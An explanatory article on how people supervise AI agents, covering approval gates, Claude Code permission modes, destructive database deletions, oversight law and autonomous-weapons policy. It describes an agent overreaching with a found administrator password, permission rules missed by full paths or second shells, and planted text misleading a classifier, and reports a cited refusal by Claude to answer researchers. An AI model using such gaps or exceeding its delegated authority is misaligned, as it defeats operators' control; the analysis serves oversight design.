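# Human control of AI agents: supervision, approval before destructive actions, and direct interfaces to operators

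## How people supervise and stop automated systems

Human control of AI agents is how people direct, watch, approve, interrupt and correct the actions that AI systems take on their behalf. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The operator is the person who supervises a running system and can intervene in it. Operators worked in power plants, cockpits and factories long before language models could run commands, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

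The main dispute is over when an agent should have to wait for a person's permission, especially before a destructive action. An agent that asks too rarely may cause irreversible damage, but very frequent requests get less careful review, because people rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves (automation bias) and give a prompt less attention the more often they see it (habituation). A smaller line of research explores connecting operators to agents through brain-computer interfaces, which turn measured brain activity into input for a machine.

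Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to reset the test database and rerun the tests. The shop keeps two databases on one server, and one short command can delete either of them. The test database, `shop_test`, holds invented orders, and a script can rebuild it in a couple of minutes. The production database, `shop_prod`, holds real customers' orders, and its nightly backups are in a folder that the agent can also reach.

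### The supervisor's job

Engineers call the developer's side of this arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) uses the term for everything a person does when interacting through a computer with a complex, partly automatic process. The name comes from managing staff, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

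In the strict sense of the term, the computer also senses the results of its actions and adjusts, with only blanket authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, the computer translates a command into detailed actions, without immediate feedback. The operator sees and acts through the computer in both cases, and so may not know which is happening. A coding agent fits the strict sense. If the reset fails with a permissions error, the agent reads the error and tries something else, which might be using an administrator's password that it found in a configuration file. That would be overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for.

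Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps:

1. Planning: deciding what the computer should do and when to shut it down. Here the developer might decide that the agent gets a password for `shop_test` and nothing else.
2. Instructing: giving the computer the plan, which in this case means typing the request.
3. Monitoring: watching the run and making small corrections, such as telling the agent to skip a slow test.
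4. Intervening: breaking into the automatic process to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand.
5. Learning: using the experience to plan better. After a scare, the developer takes the production password off the machine.

The steps feed back into each other at different speeds. Small corrections happen almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and learning changes the plan most slowly. In *Automation*, a later, short statement, Sheridan added diagnosing the problem as a sixth function between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis deserves its own place because a developer who notices that the shop's website is down has to work out that the agent dropped the wrong database before any intervention will help.

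In Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 account, the simplest intervention is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. In a nuclear power plant, by contrast, automatic safeguards respond to extreme abnormalities by themselves, and the operators handle the follow-up and all the less threatening failures. Sheridan and Hennessy still thought people were far better than computers in nonroutine circumstances, partly because engineers could not quantify what they wanted the system to do. Their comparison is more than forty years old, but it is still hard to write down everything one wants, as it was for the developer who never typed an instruction to leave the customers' orders alone.

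Sheridan and Hennessy assumed that one person cannot be aware of everything that happens in an automated system, and might not be able to weigh all the relevant facts even with full access to them. They therefore wanted the system to supply only the information a decision needs, in an understandable form, to draw attention to failures, and to suggest courses of action or at least lay out the likely results of each. They also pointed out that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts the system too little spends time rechecking details and may end up doing the job by hand.

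### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it, so if the person does nothing, the system does not act. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input.

The terms are common in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* defined on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Its 2013 *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* matched that category to the US Defense Department's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". *Losing Humanity* also treated a weapon with a human nominally on the loop as in effect out of the loop if supervision is very limited. This qualification applies well to software. A developer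 who watches an agent's log during a ten-minute test run is on the loop for the run, but hardly for the deletion of a small database partway through, which can take less than a second.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, described gradations between full human control and full automation. The scale that people now cite under their names has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only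 on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

Level 5 is the human in the loop, and level 6 is one version of the human on the loop. They differ in what happens when the human doesn't respond. If the developer is away when an agent proposes a deletion, a level 5 agent waits for approval, while a level 6 agent goes ahead once the time for a veto has passed.

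A single scale also hides differences between the stages of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later split automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. Coding agents, for example, usually read files freely but stop for approval before they write.

### One command from proposal to result

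A language model can delete data only by producing a structured request, which the program around it executes before returning the result. In their literature review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call such a request a tool invocation and argue that permission should be decided at each invocation. Authority passes from the user and the organisation that deploys the agent, through the agent and any sub-agents, to the tool. A valid password does not show that the user delegated authority for a particular action. In the shop, the administrator's password opens both databases, but the developer's request covered only one.

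Suppose Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is in Manual mode and proposes `dropdb -f shop_test`, which would disconnect anyone using the `shop_test` database and then delete it. The call goes through a series of checks. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the first are hooks, which are custom checks that can reject the call or pass it on. Even if a hook returns "allow", the rules that forbid an action or require asking the user still apply.

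Anthropic's Claude Code next checks its permission rules in a fixed order: deny, then ask, then allow. It applies the first rule that matches, even if another is more specific. If the shop has an ask rule for `dropdb *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, the operator gets a prompt even for the test database, `shop_test`, and even if a narrower allow rule covers it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call this an approval gate and give a different order: deny, then allow, then ask a person about whatever remains. Under that order, a careless allow rule can let through an action that someone meant to review. In both designs the gate is outside the model, so telling Claude in writing to keep away from production affects what it attempts, but not what Claude Code permits.

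The approval gate can miss destructive commands because its rules match the text of a command. Anthropic's rules catch `dropdb` inside a longer chain of commands, but miss it when it is called by its full path or through a second shell. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. The missed command would normally still produce a prompt in Manual mode, since most shell commands do, so the problem matters more in other modes.

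The operator now sees an approval prompt, a message that pauses the agent and asks a person to allow or refuse one action. Anthropic's sample prompt for running tests has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, a notice that the command requires approval, and the possible answers. For the reset, the prompt might show "Reset the test database" above `dropdb -f shop_test`. If the agent had picked up the wrong database name, the description could well be the same, and the only warning on the screen would be the word `prod` in the command.

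AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes showing reviewers only the proposed action as a mistake. It recommends also showing them the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences. Without these details, a colleague who gets the request by email lacks even the partial context that a developer has from following the session.

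The answers work as follows:

- "Yes" runs the command once. The operator can attach a comment, but Claude Code passes it to the agent only after the command has run. "Yes, but make sure it's the test one" arrives too late.
- "Yes, and don't ask again" runs the command and, for shell commands, saves an allow rule that normally covers future sessions in the same project. A saved rule for `dropdb *` would cover `shop_prod` next month.
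- "No" with a comment refuses the command and gives the agent the comment as the reason, and the agent carries on. A bare "No" in the main conversation stops the agent's turn.

Some prompts also offer a switch to auto mode, in which an automated reviewer, a second model, judges actions in the operator's place.

The second answer, as AWS puts it, is to have people decide when they grant permission rather than when the agent acts. AWS would tie each grant to a specific command or resource, make it revocable, and either exclude high-risk operations or have people reconfirm them on a schedule. It also recommends logging the reviewer, the request and response times, the operation, and the outcome for every decision. If nobody answers in time, the default should be to block the operation. Similarly, in unattended runs that start in Manual mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless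 a rule or another configured mechanism grants it.

All this describes Manual mode, where most people no longer start. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* guide, recent versions of Claude Code open interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless another mode has been set. Explicit ask rules still trigger a prompt in auto mode, and Anthropic advises against replacing review with auto mode for sensitive operations. So the developer who wants to be sure of being asked before the agent acts on `shop_prod` has to set that up beforehand.

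### Ways to intervene

An operator's first chance to approve an agent's work is at the planning stage. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores and writes a proposal but doesn't change the source files until the operator accepts it. The operator can edit the plan, send it back, or accept it and then choose whether to review each edit or let auto mode take over. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a wrong idea, such as resetting both databases, but a poor way to catch a wrong detail, because the exact command may not exist yet. An operator who approves actions one at a time can check the real command but, after many approvals, may have lost track of its purpose.

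Interrupting an agent means stopping it mid-task, usually to redirect it. The operator has to notice the problem in time, and a badly timed interruption can leave work half done. For example, if the operator interrupts after the agent has dropped the test database `shop_test` but before it has rebuilt it, there is no test database left. Changing the rules during a run is a milder way to intervene. Claude Code applies a new rule from the agent's next action onward, so the rule doesn't affect a command that is already running.

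Taking over goes further, since the operator does the work by hand and needs to know what state the agent left things in. Shutting the agent down means ending its process or withdrawing its credentials. This prevents further damage but does not restore a database that the server has already deleted.

Undoing is the only form of control that works after the fact, and it requires an earlier state to restore. Claude Code's accept-edits mode relies on it. The agent changes files in the project folder without asking, and the operator reviews the changes later, usually using version control to reverse any that are unwanted. The mode also lets the agent delete files in that folder with `rm` without asking. If the test database were a file there, the agent could delete it without approval, which is fine if a script can rebuild the data.

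### What makes an action destructive

A destructive action does damage that is hard or impossible to undo. Huang and Zhou sort actions by reversibility and by impact, which is how much damage a mistake would do. Impact can usefully be split into the extent of the damage and who suffers it, because the person who approves an action is often not the one harmed if it goes wrong.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Extent of the damage | Who is affected |
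|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `shop_test` | Yes, by running a script | A few minutes' work | The developer |
| Delete `shop_prod`, backups intact | Mostly, by restoring last night's copy | An outage and up to a day of orders | Customers and staff |
| Delete `shop_prod` and its backups | Probably not | All the order records | Customers, staff and the business itself |

The last two rows use the same command to remove the database, but only one database has a backup, and a rule that matches command text can't detect that difference. Broad categories have a similar weakness. AWS's baseline lets an agent read freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk writes, and reserves stricter approval for operations such as payments, data deletion and messages to outsiders. If only the type of action counts, deleting either database requires strict approval, and the developer soon gets a stream of prompts about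 made-up orders. AWS therefore recommends that the classifier consider the target as well as the type of action. It also recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, since text planted in the material an agent reads could cause a language model to misclassify a request as low-risk. Huang and Zhou warn, however, that with finer categories the classifier can become a maintenance burden.

Actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. If a disk is filling up, an agent might propose deleting old backups, and a reasonable operator might agree because the live database is fine. If the agent then deletes the live database by mistake an hour later, nobody can restore it because the backups are gone. Huang and Zhou recognise this danger and propose containment, which means setting nested limits on which files, networks and services the agent can reach. These limits are meant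 to block a harmful sequence regardless of what anyone approved. A shop could, for example, keep its backups under an account whose password the agent never has.

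## Arguments and rules for and against a required human decision

Keeping backups out of an agent's reach removes one danger. Someone still has to decide whether the agent can act freely on everything else it can reach or must wait for a person's approval. Operators usually decide this themselves, but governments have begun to decide it for them in fields such as employment and warfare.

Some rules on human oversight require only that a person be present while the system runs. Others require that the person be able to intervene, and a few require that a person decide each case before the system acts. Only this last kind puts a human in the loop. People often cite the weaker rules as if they did the same, which makes it hard to tell which requirement they are defending.

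### Catching what the machine misses

A person may have information that the agent lacks and that its command wouldn't reveal. For example, the developer at the online shop might know that a colleague has spent the week using `shop_test` to reproduce a rare bug, and that no script can rebuild that data.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that testing an agent beforehand can't replace such knowledge. Developers build agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so they can't list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance. Thorough tests of multi-step behaviour also cost more than most companies that deploy agents can afford. Reading the output afterwards isn't enough either, because some errors don't show in it and some damage is permanent. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a person has to judge an agent's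 actions while it is running.

Ben Green doubts that people can do that job in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared what 41 policies prescribing human oversight expected of people with what research had found. In that research, people were bad at judging when an algorithm was wrong. They followed poor advice and overrode good advice, and their corrections often made decisions less accurate.

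Green's evidence mostly concerns people who receive a prediction, such as a judge who sees a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend and can't look up the right answer. An operator asked to approve a deletion can often check the relevant facts, such as which database the command names. The case for a human check is therefore good when the person knows a relevant fact and the approval prompt includes the right question, but poor when a proper review would mean redoing the agent's work. Experiments are needed to measure how many harmful commands reviewers stop.

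### Permission from the right person

Even an agent that never made a mistake would need permission. A shop's agent might correctly calculate that deleting older order records would save money, but the decision would still belong to the shop. Surapani and colleagues base their account of agent security on this idea, treating the human user as the source of an agent's authority. In their account, every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

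People can give permission in advance, though. An employee with a company credit card doesn't call the finance department before each purchase. Surapani and colleagues want a check at every tool call, but software can compare the call with what the user delegated, and a person has to decide only when that comparison doesn't settle whether the call is allowed. If the developer has just told the agent to delete `shop_test`, asking for permission to delete it might catch a mistake, but it gives the agent no new authority. This argument supports stopping an agent when it would go beyond its instructions, rather than before every dangerous action.

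The person who approves an action is often not the person it affects. The developer can't consent on behalf of customers whose orders disappear. European data protection law handles this by giving rights to the affected person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person can still demand that a human step in, and can contest the result. Involving a human only on request takes far fewer reviewers than requiring one for every decision.

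### Someone to answer for it

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a machine learns as it operates, its makers and operators can't fully predict what it will do, so blaming either of them for the harm it causes seems unfair. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon, so using one would be unethical. Requiring a human decision seems to close the gap, because an identifiable person then chose the action.

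Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, thinks that requiring a human decision often puts responsibility on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure because they were the nearest human, even though they had little real control. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

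An approval prompt can easily turn the person who answers it into a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Suppose a developer approves a request described as "Reset the test database", but the command below it names the production database, `shop_prod`. The log will show the developer's name, the time and a "yes", but probably not that this was the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon or that the description was misleading.

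Defenders of answerability can accept most of this. Elish objects to a mismatch between responsibility and control, so her argument doesn't excuse a careless operator who had the time, information and power to refuse. But it does weaken the link between answerability and approval. A company can name the person who answers for an agent's permissions before the agent runs, and the law can hold the company liable without finding a person who approved the action. Wanting someone to answer for what an agent does is therefore a much better reason to assign responsibility in advance than to add approval prompts.

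### Killing and dismissal

Some people object to leaving certain decisions to a machine however well it makes them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a human being should deliberate before a weapon takes a life, and that letting a machine kill without such deliberation treats the victims as less than human. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has long taken a similar position. In a statement quoted in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the ICRC urged that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". It also objects on practical grounds that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not.

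The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known reply in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Frightened or angry soldiers commit atrocities. If a machine could follow the laws of war more reliably than they do, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. It is also not obvious that a gun crew shows the victim much respect when it fires a shell from twenty miles away and never sees the target. A supporter of Heyns can answer that the crew could have refused to fire.

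The central question is whether it matters that a person weighed the decision or only how the decision turns out, and error rates cannot settle it. If Heyns is right, a signature is not enough, because an officer who confirms a target in a few seconds without considering it has hardly deliberated.

Dismissal from a job is a less extreme case of the same kind. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's new law on the subject, said that no "robo boss" should ever fire or discipline a worker, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. He reasoned that AI systems are prone to errors, bias and misjudgments. Those reasons would weaken if the systems became more accurate, but "ever" rules out automated dismissal even then. The argument from dignity gives little reason to require a human decision before an agent deletes the shop's databases. Deleting the customers' orders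 wrongs people through its consequences, so they would have little to object to if an agent never did it by mistake.

### Too slow and too few

One objection to requiring a human decision is that people can't act fast enough. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Automated defenses have their own dangers, as when US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but a missile could sink the ship while the crew deliberates.

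For software agents, the shortage is mostly of people. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the failures that concern them. They also point out that once agents from several organisations interact, no single organisation controls them all. The shop can require approval for its own agent's actions, but it cannot require it for those of a supplier's agent that reacts to the shop's orders.

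Researchers, officials and company staff who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities accepted that people can't approve every action in a long chain. The meeting's oversight principle calls for human decisions at defined points, based on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It also allows approval requirements to be relaxed as an agent proves reliable. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists more specific triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set.

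An agent's good record on routine tasks may not justify relaxing approval, because that record may not cover the cases where approval matters. An agent that has reset the test database two hundred times has shown very little about what it will do when a configuration file points to production by mistake.

The objection that people are too slow is also weaker for destructive actions than for most others. Deleting a database can usually wait until tomorrow, and the delay causes little more than annoyance. Missile defence is unusual because doing nothing also has irreversible consequences. And a company that runs more agents than its staff can supervise has chosen to do so. How often it is worth asking for approval still depends on how likely an error is and how much each interruption disrupts work. But these points suggest that human slowness is a reason to ask about fewer actions, and only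 rarely a reason not to ask about deletions.

### Approval as a formality

Mitchell and colleagues want people to supervise agents, but they think current practice makes people worse at it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, so they approve prompt after prompt to keep the work moving and stop reading closely. As the agent does more, they lose track of what it is doing and eventually lose some of the skill they would need to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system becomes more capable.

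Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later models on it. A tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. Training on those approvals would favour such plans, making the next user even less likely to look closely.

Their evidence for the decline in skill is uneven. Much of it comes from people who used AI for their own tasks, as in one study that measured brain activity during essay writing, and from developers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise a coding agent. This is some evidence that relying on AI weakens the relevant skills, but weaker evidence that approving an agent's actions does so, and even weaker evidence of how fast the skills decline.

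Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan that is already running. This shows that adapting will be harder, but not that it won't happen. Another suggestion is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations require the attention users are already losing, and can themselves mislead. Others expect that well-aligned agents won't need watching. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven, and add that training on the preferences of worn-out users could make matters worse.

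Their remedy is to keep human oversight and invest much more in the overseer. A reviewer might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's. An employer can plant known errors in the agent's output and treat a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. Reviewers can rotate. The person who approves an action should not be the one who benefits from it, so the developer, who wants the reset finished before lunch, is a poor choice.

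These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues concede that tracking how reviewers behave is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that stop them from relying too heavily on AI. They therefore defend human approval only when the organisation supports the people who give it. Without that support, requiring approval may leave an organisation less safe than before if managers drop other safeguards because they believe somebody is checking.

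### Oversight as an excuse

Green goes further and argues that policies which rely on human oversight can legitimise bad systems. An agency can defend an algorithm that is too unreliable to use alone by promising that a person will make the final decision. If that person can't correct the algorithm, a faulty system goes into use and front-line staff take the blame for its mistakes.

He would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that people can do the oversight it plans. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

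Green's critics can say that this leaves people unprotected in the meantime. Even a weak duty to involve a human gives a dismissed worker something to invoke in court, while the institutions Green proposes mostly don't exist, and a small online shop will never have a public review. But Green accepts human oversight where evidence supports it, so the disagreement is largely about whether to rely on oversight before or after testing it. His point also suggests that anyone setting up an agent should ask whether they would give it the production password if nobody were going to read the prompts. If they wouldn't, the case for the agent's safety depends entirely on the person reading them.

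### What makes control meaningful

Campaigners and diplomats often answer such criticisms by asking for *meaningful* human control, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the weapons debate in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
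- Tracing: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's older theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for actions that come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

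On this definition, a required human decision is neither sufficient nor necessary for control. If the developer approves a deletion without knowing that the configuration file points to production, a human is in the loop, but the deletion doesn't track what anyone at the shop wants. If an engineer who understands the agent gives it a password that opens only `shop_test` and accepts responsibility for the result, the agent can delete the test database without an approval prompt and still come close to meeting both conditions.

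The definition doesn't settle whose reasons count when the developer wants speed and the customers want their orders kept safe, and it sets no threshold for how well a system must track those reasons. Anyone who shares Heyns's view will also find it too permissive, because a weapon could respond perfectly to its commander's reasons and still kill a particular person whom nobody had considered.

### What civil rules demand

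Public descriptions of the main rules tend to make them sound stricter than they are.

| Rule | What it demands | What people often take it to demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can monitor, override and stop high-risk systems | A person approves each output |
| California SB 947 | No firing or discipline "solely" by automated system; a person corroborates if the employer "primarily relies" on one | A person makes every such decision afresh |
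| US-China statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No AI in nuclear command systems |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | A person approves every strike |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them with a stop button or similar control. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, although knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

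Article 14 requires a human decision in each case only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. A coding agent that resets a shop's database would not normally count as high-risk. Even if it did, a stop button would do little to prevent a deletion that takes less than a second.

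Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer that "primarily relies" on an automated system to fire or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the decision. If the person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer who treats a score as one factor among several might avoid the duty.

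The corroboration can also be weak. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Someone who checks a low productivity score against the productivity data might find a calculation error, but is unlikely to discover that the tracking software was broken for a week. The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about the word "solely". In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, it held that an automated credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final decision.

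Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a wider bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools (Elletson 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). It would also have covered hiring, evaluations and promotions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The same article describes a companion law, AB 1883, relevant to brain-computer interfaces. From 1 January 2027, it forbids employers to use AI-powered surveillance tools to collect "neural data" from an employee's nervous system. The law's exception for safety tools has unclear limits, and an employer who wanted to monitor an operator's attention would presumably try to use it.

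### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment with no means of verification. It covers the decision but not the warning systems that inform it. Those systems matter too. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a computer's report of incoming missiles was real. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had already gone further than the 2024 statement. It committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

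For other weapons, US policy is in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US paper for UN talks explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can meet that standard by launching a weapon that then picks its own targets, so the directive doesn't require a human decision about each strike. Senior officials must approve most types of weapons that pick their own targets, before development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases.

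### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

That distinction was part of the background to a 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude models. In negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so Anthropic's terms would have been stricter than government policy.

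Anthropic held that AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not constrain military action, and government lawyers warned that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during operations, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports. Anthropic's argument, unlike Heyns's, depends on the current state of the technology and could stop applying as models improve.

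In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation provisionally in March. In August she ruled that it was "illegal and baseless".
- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other on 25 September. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges read that law as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk, with no need for hostile intent. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and an objection by Anthropic that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. One judge dissented.

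Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, with support from a former CIA director, other former security officials and Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. The rulings depend on procurement law and, in California, on whether the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, so they don't settle whether a person should have to approve a strike.

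### The UN talks

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons requires a human decision. The countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

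Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners called the outcome a watered-down mandate.

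During the conference, the ICRC called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). According to Anews, the ICRC proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest. A treaty on these terms would still allow some weapons, such as systems that shoot down missiles, to choose their own targets without a person approving each shot.

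## Models of when asking a human reduces harm

Deciding which of an agent's actions need approval means weighing the harm a reviewer would prevent against the burden of asking, and formal models make that tradeoff explicit. They leave out objections that don't depend on how much harm results, such as Heyns's view that a machine should never decide to kill. But they still suit a case like an agent deleting a company's database, because the company can put a rough price on most of what it would lose.

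### What one approval prompt is worth

Suppose an action is harmful with probability p, and a harmful action that goes ahead causes a loss L. A reviewer stops a share d of harmful actions (the catch rate) and a share f of harmless ones (the false refusal rate). Refusing a harmless action causes a loss B through delay and rework, and each review takes reviewer time worth c.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p·L. If it asks, a harmful action still gets through with probability 1 − d, so the expected loss is p·(1 − d)·L, plus (1 − p)·f·B for mistaken refusals, plus c. Asking therefore pays when

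p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·B + c

The left side is the harm that the review prevents, and the right side is the burden that the review imposes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a criterion of this kind for choosing between a person and an automatic system to detect failures. The criterion depends on the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and the probability of a failure.

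For a rough calculation, suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, a mistaken refusal costs $5, and a review costs $0.50 (thirty seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers in an experiment stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and that people refuse 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. The first figure gives d = 0.136. If hardly any of the prompts in ordinary use are for harmful actions, f = 0.03 is a reasonable guess.

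The right side is then $0.65. If the action could destroy the production database at a loss of $100,000, the left side is 0.001 × 0.136 × $100,000, or $13.60, and the prompt saves about twenty times what it costs. If the loss would be only $1,000, the left side is $0.14, and the prompt costs almost five times what it saves. The prompt breaks even at a loss of about $4,800.

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer is very sensitive to p, which a small shop is unlikely to know to within a factor of ten. If one action in 100,000 were harmful, asking would cost more than it saved, even for the production database. The cost of a mistaken refusal matters much less, since raising it from $5 to $50 only brings the right side to $2.

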